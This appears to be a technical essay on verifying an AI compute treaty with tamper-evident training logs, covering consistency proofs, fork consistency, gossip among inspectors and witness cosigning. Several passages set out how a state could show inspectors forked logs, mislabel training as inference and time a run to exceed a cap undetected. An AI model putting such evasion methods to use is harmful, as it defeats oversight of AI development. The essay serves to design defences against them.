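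Equivocation pays when no single false history would satisfy every reader. Each reader knows some facts from outside the log and accepts only a history that fits those facts and stays within the agreement. Write A₁ for the set of histories that reader 1 would accept, A₂ for reader 2, and so on:

```
A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ is not empty:           one false log can satisfy everyone
the intersection is empty, but no Aᵢ is:  only a split view can
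some Aᵢ is empty:                         no log can satisfy that reader
```

Kent describes a case from the web in which no single tree would satisfy both the browser and the website's owner. An attacker has a false certificate for the website. A browser that insisted on proof of logging would reject the certificate if it were missing from the log, but the owner would recognise it as false and raise the alarm if it were there. The operator therefore shows the owner, or whoever monitors the log on the owner's behalf, a tree without the certificate, and shows other readers a tree that includes it.

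Treaty partners could also know different things about the state. One may have inspected a particular site, another may have an informant in a laboratory, and a third may know how many chips its own companies sold to the state. To show each partner a different version of the log, the state has to guess what each one knows. If it underestimates what a partner knows, that partner can tell that its version is false. If a partner learns something new later, the state cannot correct entries it has already shown that partner.

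A state might also prepare several branches and choose one only after an audit challenge reveals what the auditor will ask about. This works only if the auditor does not yet hold a signed tree head covering the entries in question, because a signed tree head commits the state to showing that auditor one branch.

### Two sites and one cap

Suppose an agreement limits a state's total training to 1.0×10²⁶ operations a quarter. The state has two sites, North and South, and uses 0.8×10²⁶ operations a quarter for training at each, for a total of 1.6×10²⁶, 60% over the cap. One inspecting party physically checks North and another checks South. Each party knows the other site exists and roughly how many chips it has, so the state cannot leave a site out of the log. It can only choose whether to label the work at each site as training or inference (running finished models).

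This gives four possible logs:

| Label for North | Label for South | Training in the log | North's inspector | South's inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training | 1.6×10²⁶ | Sees a breach of the cap | Sees a breach of the cap |
| Training | Inference | 0.8×10²⁶ | Accepts | Finds a false label |
| Inference | Training | 0.8×10²⁶ | Finds a false label | Accepts |
| Inference | Inference | 0 | Finds a false label | Finds a false label |

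No single log satisfies both inspectors, but each would accept one of the four. The state therefore shows North's inspector the log that labels South as inference, and South's inspector the log that labels North as inference. Each inspector finds that the site they checked matches its entry and concludes that the state is 20% below the cap.

The two logs also show the same totals, 0.8×10²⁶ operations of training and 0.8×10²⁶ of inference, so the inspectors would find no discrepancy if they compared only those figures. To find one, they would have to compare the figures for each site or the root hashes.

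The more sites a state has, the further it could exceed the cap this way. With ten sites and ten inspectors who each see only one site, the state could train up to the full cap at every site and use ten times what the agreement allows.

The example's most important assumption is that the inspectors do not tell each other what they found. If each of them said "my site was training", they would uncover the breach without any cryptography. An agreement might well forbid sharing findings, since they can contain secrets. Comparing root hashes would reveal the conflict without disclosing what happened at either site.

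The example also assumes that an inspector can recognise training on site but not from a distance. Scher and Thiergart support the second assumption, as they think it would probably be difficult to classify a data centre's work from outside measurements such as power consumption when a state is trying to mislead the observer. But the amount of work to disguise is large. If a chip sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, 0.8×10²⁶ operations in a 90-day quarter take about 26,000 chips, and the state has to falsely label some 56 million chip-hours as other work.

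The split view also requires that no independent record of the other site reaches the inspector. If South had the network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose, and North's inspector received the hashes, South would probably show far too little outgoing traffic for a centre that serves customers. The state would have to argue that the output stayed inside the building. North's inspector must also have no right to open entries from South, because otherwise the inspector could challenge random records. By Cankaya and colleagues' formula, if a fraction p of the records is false, k challenges catch the misreporting with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Even if only half of South's records were false, ten challenges would expose the state with a probability of 99.9%.

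The state must also know which inspector will visit which site before it shows anyone the log. If an inspector received the tree head first and then drew the site by lot, the state would have prepared the wrong branch half the time.

If the cap applied to single runs instead of the state's total, two separate runs of 0.8×10²⁶ would be legal and the state would have nothing to hide. One run spread over both sites would still break the cap, and Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let separate data centres work as one.

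A cap on total training may be too crude. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only total training operations, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to stop covert development. Requiring records of individual workloads would make the attack harder, because the state would have to fabricate a quarter's worth of inference records for each site instead of changing one label.

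The state could not use any of the four logs to satisfy an inspector who checked both sites in the same quarter. It would have to hide the training at one of the sites while the inspector was inside the building.

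## Consistency proofs between two versions of a log

A state that has forked its log can keep passing the one test meant to catch changes to old entries. In that test, an inspector who accepted an earlier tree head receives a newer one and asks for a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the newer log begins with everything in the older one. RFC 6962 (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) defines how the log operator generates the proof. RFC 9162, by Laurie and colleagues, keeps that method and adds a step-by-step procedure for checking the proof.

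### From three entries to seven

Suppose an inspector holds a tree head for three entries with root R3, and the state now presents one for seven entries with root R7. As before, h2 is the hash of entry d2, h01 is the hash covering d0 and d1, and so on:

```
R3    = H(01 ‖ h01 ‖ h2)

h23   = H(01 ‖ h2 ‖ h3)        h0123 = H(01 ‖ h01 ‖ h23)
h45   = H(01 ‖ h4 ‖ h5)        h456  = H(01 ‖ h45 ‖ h6)
R7    = H(01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h456)
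```

The old root, R3, does not appear in the new tree. With only three entries, h2 had no neighbour and joined h01 directly, but now it joins h3 first. The operator therefore has to supply hashes from which the inspector can compute both roots.

To find the pieces, the operator repeatedly splits the new list, which has n entries, m of them old. The split comes after the first k entries, where k is the largest power of two smaller than n, as when building the tree.

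- If m ≤ k, everything to the right of the split is new. The operator records the hash of the right part and repeats the procedure on the left part.
- If m > k, everything to the left is old. The operator records the hash of the left part and repeats the procedure on the right part, which still contains m − k old entries.
- Once the remaining part contains only old entries, the operator records its hash and stops. If that part is the entire old log, the operator leaves its hash out, because the inspector already has it.

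With m = 3 and n = 7, the operator splits after d3, records h456 and moves to the left part. It splits that part after d1, records h01 and moves right to d2 and d3. Splitting those gives h3 for the new entry and h2 for the old one. The operator sends the four hashes in reverse order: h2, h3, h01, h456. (Laurie and colleagues, who use the same example, label them c, d, g and l.)

The inspector now works upwards from h2, keeping one running value for each tree:

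```
hash used    old tree                       new tree
h2           h2                             h2
h3           (unchanged)                    H(01 ‖ h2 ‖ h3)      = h23
h01          H(01 ‖ h01 ‖ h2) = R3          H(01 ‖ h01 ‖ h23)    = h0123
h456         (unchanged)                    H(01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h456) = R7
```

The inspector uses hashes of old entries to compute both the old and new roots, and hashes of new entries to compute only the new root. The inspector works out which hashes are which from the sizes of the two log versions, so the operator cannot influence this step. The proof passes only if both computed roots match the ones the operator signed.

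Some proofs are shorter. The proof from four entries to seven needs only h456, because the inspector already has the old root, h0123. The proof from six entries to seven needs h45, h6 and h0123.

A proof for a log of n entries contains at most ⌈log2(n)⌉ + 1 hashes. For a billion entries, that is 31 hashes, or 992 bytes with SHA-256. A training log would reach a billion entries if a state recorded every step of 10,000 runs of 100,000 steps each. An inspector who checked such a log every week for five years would receive at most about 260 kilobytes of proofs, whereas the hashes of all the entries would fill 32 gigabytes.

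### Why a false proof needs a hash collision

Suppose the inspector has accepted R3 and the state then wants to replace d1 with d1′. The state builds a seven-entry tree containing d1′ and signs the root. It then needs four strings that pass the check above. We call the string in the place of h01 "x".

In the old-tree column, x must combine with another string to give R3. The real h01 and h2 also give R3, so either x equals h01 or the state has found a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. In the new-tree column, the same reasoning from the new root downwards shows that x must equal h01′, the hash covering d0 and d1′. Since the inspector uses the same x in both columns, h01 and h01′ would have to be equal, even though they come from different entries. That again requires a collision.

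Dowling, Günther and colleagues (2016) proved in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* that, for logs of any length, a valid consistency proof between the roots of two lists of entries yields a hash collision if the first list is not the beginning of the second. Anyone can extract the collision from the lists and the proof. The guarantee therefore rests only on the assumption that nobody can find collisions in the hash function. For SHA-256, a brute-force search would take about 2¹²⁸ hash computations, but nobody has proved that no faster method exists.

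Dowling and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Crosby that if a valid consistency proof connects two trees, they must have the same entry at any position where the operator can prove inclusion in both. An inspector who has audited the records behind d1 therefore does not need to audit them again each time the log grows.

A valid proof does not show that the hashes were computed from any entries. The state could use a random string in place of h456 and sign the resulting root, and the proof would still pass. The inspector would detect the substitution only by asking to see d4, d5 or d6.

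### Valid proofs on both branches

When the state in the opening example adds d4 to both inspectors' copies, the consistency proof consists of the single hash h4, because four is a power of two. Both inspectors receive the same proof:

```
inspector 1:   H(01 ‖ R  ‖ h4) = R5
inspector 2:   H(01 ‖ R′ ‖ h4) = R5′
```

The inspectors could compare their proofs and find them identical even though their histories are incompatible. Later proofs would differ, but a single altered entry changes at most one hash in each proof, because the hashes cover separate parts of the log. For instance, the proof from five entries to six contains R for one inspector and R′ for the other.

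The state can continue like this indefinitely because, as Treitz notes, the check ties a reader's current view only to that reader's own earlier views. Dowling and colleagues include split views among the threats they address, but their guarantee that parties have the same entries applies only to parties who hold the same tree head. The two inspectors here hold different tree heads and don't know it.

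### Fork consistency

A consistency proof makes a fork permanent but does not reveal it. Researchers first described this effect in file storage. In *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage*, Mazières and Shasha (2002) considered users who share files on a server they do not trust. They defined a property called fork consistency, which means that if the server hides even one change by one user from another, those two users will never see each other's changes again.

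Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004), in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, built a working file system with this property. They had in mind projects that keep source code on someone else's machines, and cite a 2003 break-in at the Debian Linux project that stopped development for several days while administrators looked for damage.

In a simplified version of the idea, the server keeps a list of every operation that reads or changes a file. Before doing anything, a user downloads the list and checks that it includes their own last operation. The user then adds the new operation and signs the entire list.

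Suppose user A changes a file and the server hides the change when user B reads that file. A has signed a list ending in the change, and B has signed a list that omits it and ends in B's read. Neither list is a prefix of the other, and each user will from then on sign only extensions of their own list. If the server ever shows either user a later operation by the other, the signature on it will cover a history that conflicts with the recipient's list.

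The real system replaces the full list with a signed snapshot of the files and a count of each user's operations. In this example, A's last signature includes the counts A = 3, B = 1, and B's includes A = 2, B = 2. A's signature has the higher count for A, and B's has the higher count for B, so neither state can have come before the other, and any client that sees both will detect the attack.

Li and colleagues call fork consistency the strongest form of integrity possible without a trusted party online. Logs of public keys for encrypted messaging now rely on the same property. In *Key Transparency Architecture*, an informational draft from an Internet Engineering Task Force working group, McMillion (2026) writes that a user who has received a forked view keeps it forever and rejects every later answer that conflicts with it. McMillion adds that this gives users ample opportunity to detect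 the fork but does not detect it by itself.

Applying this to a training log is an inference. An important difference is that SUNDR's users write as well as read, so each user's signed operations give the others evidence of what that user has seen. Treaty inspectors only read, so the log's entries contain no trace of what an inspector has seen. The state can therefore show both inspectors d4, d5 and every later entry without raising suspicion. The two copies could be identical from the fifth entry onwards, and only the tree heads would differ.

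An agreement could restore some of the lost protection by letting inspectors write to the log. Li and colleagues suggest a "time stamp box", a trusted machine that updates one file every five seconds. Users who see its latest update know that the server could have separated them for at most five seconds. In a training log, each inspecting party could add a dated, signed entry every week containing the last tree head it had accepted. The state could not alter an entry without forging a signature. It would have to either show the entry to the other parties, which would expose the fork, or leave out an entry they were expecting.

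### The cost of a fork over a long treaty

Without a hash collision, no consistency proof can lead from R′ to a log that begins with R, so the state has to keep the inspectors apart for as long as they use the log. A later government that wanted to comply would inherit both branches and could not return to a single log without exposing what its predecessor had done.

The state could also make a mistake in any delivery. If two inspectors each receive a tree head every week for ten years, the state has to send 1,040 tree heads, each from the right branch. If the chance of a mix-up were 1 in 10,000 each time, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 10%, twice the 5% that the state could tolerate in the earlier example.

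The number of parties shown each history also affects how hard the attack is to hide. To isolate one of ten inspecting parties, the state has to keep nine pairs of parties from comparing tree heads. If it shows one history to five parties and another to the other five, it has to keep 25 pairs from comparing them, and any one of those pairs could expose the attack.

The state faces these difficulties only if the two inspecting parties might compare what they see. If they have agreed never to share anything, the state mainly has to keep careful records, and it could probably automate most of that work.

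If an inspector lost the old tree head or failed to pass it on to a successor, the inspecting party could no longer reject the other branch, and the state could quietly switch that party to it. Chuat and colleagues show that a reader can safely discard an older tree head after proving that a newer one extends it, so an inspecting party needs to keep at least one, which takes up a few hundred bytes at most.

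The state could also welcome a reason to close the log, such as the need for a new hash function, because a new log has no earlier tree head that it must be consistent with. An agreement could prevent this by requiring the new log's first entry to contain the old log's last tree head. The state would then have to show its two inspectors different first entries, so the fork would carry over to the new log.

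### Tree heads of equal and unequal size

When two inspectors compare tree heads, what they learn depends on the tree sizes. If both heads cover four entries but have different roots, R and R′, no append-only history can contain both. The two signed heads are then enough to prove that the operator signed conflicting versions of the log. RFC 6962 calls such a pair "cryptographic proof of that log's misbehavior".

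Suppose one inspector holds R for four entries and the other holds R5′ for five. An honest log would also have different roots at these two sizes, so the inspectors need a consistency proof to find out whether the larger log extends the smaller one. They would normally ask the operator for it.

A dishonest operator cannot produce a valid proof, but it can fail to answer or blame a network fault. Chuat and colleagues point out that such a failure leaves "no tangible evidence" of dishonesty. Their protocol for web browsers and servers therefore has two kinds of alarm. An inconsistency message contains contradictory signed tree heads, so anyone who receives it can stop trusting the log immediately. A warning says only that the log is unresponsive or has sent an invalid proof, so each recipient must contact the log and confirm the problem before passing the warning on.

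An invalid proof is weak evidence because RFC 6962 does not require operators to sign proofs, so the inspector cannot show that the bad list of hashes came from the operator. Chuat and colleagues note that signed proofs could help in some cases. An agreement could require them, but the state could still refuse to answer.

An operator sending an invalid proof would also have to choose hashes that rebuild neither the older signed root nor the newer one. If the hashes rebuilt only the newer root, they would show that the newer log begins differently from the older log. They would then be evidence against the operator no matter who sent them.

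An agreement could largely avoid the problem by fixing the log sizes at which the state signs tree heads, for example after every new entry, and requiring the state to give every tree head to every inspecting party. Each party should then keep all of them, even though one would be enough to protect its own view of the log. Any two parties could compare roots at a size they had in common without involving the state. An inspecting party would notice if the state withheld the tree head for a particular size.

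### What reading every entry adds

An inspector can also do without the operator's proofs by downloading the whole log and computing the root. The inspector hashes the entries in order and merges complete trees of equal size, as in a Merkle mountain range, and so keeps only about thirty hashes at any time, even for a billion entries.

A training log with one entry per run could be much smaller than the logs that monitors download on the web. Ten thousand entries of 32 bytes each would take 320 kilobytes, so every inspecting party could keep a full copy. Consistency proofs would save much data only in logs that recorded individual training steps or network packets.

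An inspector can also read just the new entries. In the example of three and seven entries, the inspector would hash d3 through d6 and check that the results match h3 and h456 in the proof. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a consistency proof as two summaries, one of the old entries and one of the new, which the reader merges to get the new root. An inspector who had stored h01 and h2 as the summary of the old log could therefore download the four new entries and compute R7 without any proof from the state.

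An inspector who reads the entries can rule out that random strings have replaced parts of the log, because the inspector has seen the data behind every hash. But if the entries are themselves commitments, the inspector still has to ask the state to open them to learn what they commit to.

A full copy also solves the problem of unequal sizes. The inspector who holds R5′ can compute the root of the first four entries, find that it is R′, and compare it with the R that the other inspector received. The state's cooperation is no longer necessary, and the evidence is short. Anyone who has the two signed tree heads and the hashes R′ and h4 can check that

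```
H(01 ‖ R′ ‖ h4) = R5′     and     R′ ≠ R
```

Unless someone has found a hash collision, the five-entry log that the state signed does not begin with the four-entry log it also signed. The inspectors do not have to show anyone the entries. But a full copy of the log does not record what the state showed others, so the inspectors can do this calculation only after another party gives them its tree head.

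## Comparing tree heads among inspecting parties

Readers of a log can expose a split view by exchanging tree heads, a practice engineers call gossip. Two readers swap their latest tree heads and check the operator's signature on both. They then compare the roots, using a consistency proof or a full copy of the log if the tree sizes differ. A reader who finds a contradiction keeps both signed tree heads and sends them to everyone else who relies on the log.

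Web browsers have no practical way to contact each other, so the main designs differ in who carries tree heads between them.

### Websites as go-betweens

Chuat and colleagues proposed in 2015 that browsers and websites exchange tree heads. A browser would attach a tree head to its encrypted request for a page, and the site would return one with the page. Both would check that the tree head covering more entries extends the other, then keep it. A popular site would thus pass tree heads between visitors who never meet.

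In the simplest version, the browser and the site often hold tree heads of different sizes, so each has to ask the log for a consistency proof. In a second version, every message contains two tree heads and the proof that connects them, so the recipient usually doesn't need to contact the log. This also makes it harder for someone watching the log's traffic to tell who is comparing tree heads.

Chuat and colleagues simulated a year of web traffic in 112 countries, with a new tree head every two hours. About 2.5 million users (0.1% of the total) and 287 popular sites took part. The simple version added requests to the log equal to 8.58% of all encrypted connections, and the second version added only 0.0058%. On average, 70–74% of participating browsers held a tree head from the past 24 hours, and 64–67% did when google.com was the only participating site. Without gossip, fewer than 22% did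 if they contacted the log only about certificates they had not seen before.

The simulation measured how fast tree heads spread but did not include an attack. Oxford, Parker and Ryan, in *Quantitative Verification of Certificate Transparency Gossip Protocols*, calculated how fast the same protocols would detect an attack in a model with five browsers and five sites. One browser holds a tree head from a forged branch, one site holds a new genuine one, and the other eight participants hold an older one consistent with both. Each browser takes part in about half the rounds. With the other settings chosen to make detection slow, a browser had a 42% chance of noticing the attack within 20 rounds, and detection took 36 rounds on average. Detection was much faster when the sites also sent tree heads to each other. Inspecting parties could contact each other directly, so they should detect an attack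 sooner than browsers that have to wait for a suitable site.

### Three channels in one draft standard

Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2018), in *Gossiping in CT*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, combined three channels:

- When a browser returns to a website, it hands over the certificates it has received in that site's name, with the logs' signed promises to include them. The site forwards these to auditors, who check whether the logs kept the promises.
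- Browsers and auditors leave tree heads at any participating website and pick up those that others have left.
- A browser sends everything to one auditor that its user trusts. The auditor then learns which sites the user visits.

Much of the draft concerns privacy. A log's operator could give one user a tree head that nobody else has, then identify that user wherever the tree head turned up. Under the draft, browsers would therefore ignore any log that issues more than one tree head an hour, and any tree head older than 14 days. This leaves at most 336 usable tree heads per log, which limits how many users the operator could track.

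An attacker might also flood a website with tree heads so that it discards an incriminating one. Nordberg and colleagues recommend that sites and browsers keep every tree head from the 14 days, which would take less than seven megabytes for 20 logs. They also advise sending gossip over connections already used for browsing, so that a censor could hardly block the gossip without disrupting the browsing. If a log repeatedly fails to connect an old tree head to a newer one, the browser may send the old one to an "Auditor of Last Resort", even after the 14 days.

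A treaty could give that last role to its secretariat, but it should not copy the 14-day limit. Inspecting parties have no anonymity to protect, and an old tree head might be the only evidence of a fork.

### Tree heads collected by the network

*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) describes a design in which browsers do not have to gossip. Routers copy the unencrypted tree heads that pass through them and send the copies to a separate computer, the challenger. Once a day, for example, the challenger asks the log to prove that the copies are consistent with tree heads it has fetched itself. The challenger connects through an anonymity network such as Tor, so the log's operator cannot tell which routers it serves, and a dishonest operator would not know which of the log's histories to show it.

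To estimate how many users this would protect, Dahlberg and colleagues traced routes for 20 days from about 3,500 networks, which together held 40% of IPv4 internet addresses. If the 32 top-ranked networks took part, they would cover 31.6% of the measured address space for connections to a Google server and 58.1% for connections to a log run by NORDUnet, which typically took longer routes.

The method does not protect a reader when the attacker controls the reader's whole route to the log, as with an inspector who reads a training log inside the host state. It also relies on the challengers being anonymous, which treaty inspectors would rarely be.

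### Why browsers still do not gossip

In 2020, Meiklejohn and colleagues quoted an earlier finding that gossip protocols had "next to no deployment in the wild". They blamed designs that needed big changes to internet infrastructure, communication among many participants, or blockchains. They proposed instead that witnesses sign each tree head before readers accept it. The draft by Nordberg and colleagues expired without becoming a standard, and the Internet Engineering Task Force lists it as dead. Ritter's blog post *A bit on certificate transparency gossip* had called the specification "perhaps too complicated to be fully implemented".

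Little had changed by September 2026. Treitz points out that browsers have no standard way to communicate with each other and are often behind home routers or firewalls. The web header that would have carried gossip through websites is now deprecated. None of the browsers Treitz examined requests inclusion proofs from logs, for reasons of privacy and efficiency. Browsers typically do not contact the logs at all, so they would need to obtain tree heads before they could compare them.

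Google has instead centralised the checking for Chrome. Acer (2025), in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, describes a monitor that tests whether logs have included certificates on time and kept their trees consistent. Some Chrome browsers also send Google a random sample of the signed promises they receive, which Google compares with the logs. Browsers don't send these samples if the user has switched off Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against dangerous sites, according to DeBlasio (2023) in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*. The arrangement depends on trust in Google because, as Treitz notes, a dishonest monitor could receive a false certificate and "sleep on it".

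Apple uses gossip in its Messages app. Fasllija describes how the app puts hashes from Apple's log of users' encryption keys into the encrypted part of a small share of messages, and the recipient's app compares them with its own hashes. Treaty partners, like Messages users, already have a private channel to parties they know.

### Ten governments instead of millions of browsers

No source studies gossip among treaty parties, so applying it to a training log is an inference. Gossip is much easier among inspecting parties because there are far fewer of them than browsers. With n parties there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so ten parties form 45, while the 2.5 million browsers in the simulation would form about three trillion.

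Each party could send every other party the size and root of its latest tree head, with a date and its own signature. Each message would take about 110 bytes. If ten parties did this weekly, they would send 90 messages a week, or about ten kilobytes.

Occasional comparisons would detect a split much more slowly. Suppose the state isolates one party out of ten, and one pair chosen at random compares tree heads each month. Nine of the 45 pairs include the isolated party, so the chance of detection is 20% a month. Detection takes five months on average, and the split has a 7% chance of going undetected for a year. If all ten parties compare tree heads, the first round reveals the split.

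The state may have signed each copy differently to trace leaks, so the parties can withhold its signatures until they find a mismatch. If two roots differ at the same tree size, the parties exchange the signed tree heads as evidence.

Confidentiality rules are a more serious obstacle. Two parties can compare roots without revealing any entries, but a tree head shows how many entries the log has, and a series of tree heads shows how fast it grows. The state might object to sharing this information, but every inspecting party receives it anyway. The agreement therefore needs a clause that lets inspectors take tree heads out of the reading room and share them with any other inspecting party.

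If the state signs a separate agreement with each partner and promises each one "a log", it can explain two different roots by saying that it keeps two logs. To prevent this, each agreement would have to name the same log and signing key. It should also name the other partners, since a partner cannot compare tree heads with others it does not know about.

Rivals may be reluctant to help each other even when the rules allow it. A party might not want to reveal how closely it follows the log, or might prefer to use a discovery as private leverage. A fixed timetable on which everyone sends a tree head would remove the first concern. Sending every message to every party would address the second, because they would all find out about a mismatch together, whereas a single collector could find one and keep quiet.

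An inspecting party that colludes with the inspected state can report whatever root the others expect. If there are only two inspecting parties, one colluder is enough to keep the split hidden. If there are more, the colluder can lie about its own view but can't stop two honest parties from finding that their roots differ, unless they depend on it to relay their messages. For example, a colluding secretariat that relays the roots could tell each party that everyone else had the same one. Signatures prevent this because the secretariat can't sign for the other parties.

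### Messages that cross the host state's network

Inspectors working in the host country may have to send their tree heads over that country's networks. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) examines the same problem in messaging apps, where users who want to check on a server can reach each other only through that server. If the users sign their messages, the server can block a message but cannot change it. This protection can fail when a user loses a device and needs a new key, because the server can announce a false key in that user's name and then forge the user's messages.

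Kucherenko and colleagues argue that every such reset requires at least one contact outside the server's channels, such as meeting a friend to scan a code. In their protocol, the user's other contacts accept the new key only after a majority of the user's contacts (and contacts of contacts) have confirmed it, because a single compromised friend could otherwise introduce a chain of false keys. They prove that either all users receive the same data or an honest user obtains evidence against the server, as long as the server has not compromised users too close together in the network of contacts.

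The proof assumes that every user is online in every round. This is unrealistic for phones, but governments could manage it with a weekly timetable. The parties could exchange keys in their capitals before the inspections begin and replace lost keys only through their embassies. Each message would include its date, so that the inspected state could not pass off an old one as new. If a message failed to arrive on time, the parties would contact each other by another route, since they could not tell a blocked message from a network fault.

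Even more simply, inspectors could send their tree heads home through an embassy, and their governments could compare them. An inspector without a trusted device could copy the root hash by hand.

### What a state could finish before the next comparison

Gossip detects a split view only after the state has created it. Suppose the state has D days from the start of a run to show it in a tree head, the parties compare every T days, and delivering and checking the messages takes L days. A state that knows the timetable would fork the log just after a comparison. The longest possible time from the start of the run to detection is then

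```
W = D + T + L
```

The table shows how many operations a state could perform in that time if each chip sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier two-site example. The left column of results is for one of those sites, and the right is for a centre with 100,000 chips.

| Days until detection (W) | 26,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0×10²³ | 3.5×10²⁴ |
| 7 | 6.3×10²⁴ | 2.4×10²⁵ |
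| 30 | 2.7×10²⁵ | 1.0×10²⁶ |
| 90 | 8.1×10²⁵ | 3.1×10²⁶ |

The larger centre would reach the example's quarterly cap of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. If D and L were close to zero, monthly comparisons would give the state just enough time to reach the cap, while weekly comparisons would stop it at about a quarter of that amount.

Comparing tree heads often helps little if the state can log its runs late. If the state has three months to log a run and the parties compare tree heads weekly, W is at least 97 days, enough for 3.4×10²⁶ operations in the larger centre. If the state had to log a run within one day of starting it, and messages took another day, W would fall to nine days and the total to 3.1×10²⁵ operations. A short logging deadline would therefore reduce W more than switching from weekly to daily comparisons.

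The parties could also make the timing of comparisons unpredictable. If they compare every 30 days, a state that starts a 25-day run just after one comparison can always finish before the next. If they instead choose the dates at random, averaging one comparison every 30 days, the chance that none falls within the next x days is e^(−x/30), whenever the state starts. Ignoring D and L, the 25-day run would then have only a 43% chance of finishing undetected.

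How much it matters to compare tree heads quickly depends on what the state wants. Even an annual comparison is a risk for a state that hopes to stay in the agreement for years, because the fork is permanent. But if the state expects the finished model to be worth more than the agreement, it only needs to avoid detection until the run ends.

Before they compare tree heads, inspecting parties may act on a false history, for instance by certifying that the state has complied. They could avoid this by treating each quarter's findings as provisional until they have compared tree heads covering the whole quarter. The state could still train the model, but it could not obtain a certificate of compliance by showing each party a different log.

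## Independent witnesses who cosign each tree head

Inspecting parties that compare tree heads only after accepting them may already have acted on a false history. Witnesses check each tree head before the parties accept it. The state sends each new tree head to several independent witnesses, and each signs it only if it extends the last one that witness signed for that log. An inspecting party rejects any tree head without enough of these cosignatures.

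### From submission to cosignature

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a cryptographic specification from the C2SP project, describes how a witness cosigns a tree head. A witness is set up with the public keys of the logs it serves, and for each log it stores the latest tree head it has signed. The log operator sends the witness the size of that tree head, a consistency proof, and the new tree head with the operator's signature. In the specification's example, a log grows from 20,852,014 entries to 20,852,163, and the proof contains four hashes.

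The witness then does the following:

1. It checks that it knows the log and that the operator's signature is valid.
2. It compares the earlier size in the request with the size it has stored. If they differ, it refuses and returns the stored size, so that an honest operator can try again with the right proof.
3. If the log has grown, it verifies the consistency proof. If the size is unchanged, it checks that the root is unchanged too.
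4. It saves the new tree head and returns a cosignature that includes the time of signing.

Suppose a witness has cosigned the root R for four entries, and the state then submits a root R′, also for four entries. The witness refuses because the roots differ. If the state instead adds a fifth entry to the log behind R′ and submits the new root R5′, it needs a consistency proof from R to R5′, which would require a hash collision. An honest witness therefore stays on one branch, as an inspector does. The witness may also keep the refused request, which contains a conflicting tree head signed by the state.

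The witness must check a new tree head against the stored one and save it in a single step that no other request can interrupt. Suppose it has stored a tree head for 90 entries, and requests for 100 and 120 entries arrive together. If checking and saving are separate steps, the witness could check both against the stored head, save the one for 120, and then overwrite it with the one for 100. The state could then submit a different continuation from entry 101, and an honest witness would cosign both branches.

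A witness restored from an old backup has the same weakness. One that has lost all its records is more vulnerable, because a witness accepts the first tree head it sees from a log without proof. A replacement witness under a treaty should therefore get its first tree head from the other witnesses, not from the state.

To check a tree head, the inspector needs only the witnesses' public keys and the quorum, which is the required number of cosignatures. The check works offline, so the state gains nothing by cutting off the inspector's communications. Syta and colleagues designed cosigning for this situation, in which an attacker controls the victim's internet access, the operator's key and a few of the witnesses.

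The timestamp in each cosignature also limits how long a state can freeze an inspector's copy of the log. Once a witness has signed a tree head for 40 entries, it will not sign one for 30, so the state cannot get a fresh date on the shorter log. If inspectors reject cosignatures more than a week old, a frozen copy becomes unusable within a week. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a public directory of encryption keys whose monitoring tool at first lacked this check and could have accepted an old tree head. Witnesses cosign the directory's tree head again every day, even when nobody has added an entry. A training log with few new entries would need a similar routine.

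### What a cosignature leaves unchecked

A witness receives hashes but never sees the entries, so it cannot tell whether d2 stands for a large or small training run, or whether any entry exists behind a hash. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log of firmware, the software built into devices. A witness could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate, so someone else has to check that.

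Syta and colleagues also want witnesses to make a few plausibility checks, such as whether the date on a statement is roughly right. But they accept that sometimes only the authority making a statement has the information to verify it. In a treaty, that authority is the state under inspection.

Cosigning would still defeat the state in the earlier example of two sites and one cap. If both inspectors insist on cosigned tree heads, the state has to show them the same log, and no single log satisfies both. But this depends on the inspectors being able to recognise training when they see it at the sites. If they could not, the state could easily have a false log cosigned.

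Witnesses also cannot tell when an entry is late. They will cosign tree heads that omit it for as long as the state withholds it, so cosigning cannot replace a short logging deadline.

Cosigning does not ensure that everyone sees the same additional text in a tree head. An operator may add lines, such as a running total of declared operations, and the cosignature covers them. But the witness vouches only for the log's name, size and root, and different witnesses may have signed different additions. A state could use this to give two inspectors different totals with the same root. An agreement should therefore require the state to put such figures in the log's entries.

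Witnesses are easier to recruit because they see no entries. A neutral government or a university could act as a witness without access to any secrets, although it would learn how fast the log grows.

### From thousands of witnesses to a handful

Syta and colleagues introduced witness cosigning in 2015, aiming for groups of witnesses too large for anyone to corrupt. In their tests, collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. Their protocol, CoSi, arranges the witnesses in a tree and merges their signatures on the way up into a single one, typically under 100 bytes, with a note of which witnesses were missing. In a test with simulated network delays of 200 milliseconds, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. Adding CoSi to a Certificate Transparency log server required changing 315 lines of code.

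In CoSi, the authority that makes the statements also chooses its witnesses and publishes the list. An inspected state could fill the list with friendly witnesses, so a treaty would have to name them.

In 2020, Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed a smaller-scale design in which witnesses don't need to communicate with each other. Each witness signs separately, and readers collect the signatures and decide which ones they need. In simulations with a delay of 100 milliseconds per message, a new tree head reached enough witnesses within half a second in two of three settings. It took about three seconds in the third, where a quarter of a small group of witnesses was dishonest and the others were online only 90% of the time. Verifying a consistency proof took about six millionths of a second.

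Meiklejohn and colleagues also proved that if enough witnesses are honest, the operator cannot show one history to a reader and a different one to someone with a full copy of the log. The proof requires the reader and the holder of the full copy to use the same set of witnesses. Their paper leaves open how to handle changes in that set, which would be hard to avoid in a treaty lasting decades.

The C2SP protocol keeps the separate signatures but makes the log operator collect them, so that readers don't have to contact the witnesses.

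### Public witnesses in 2026

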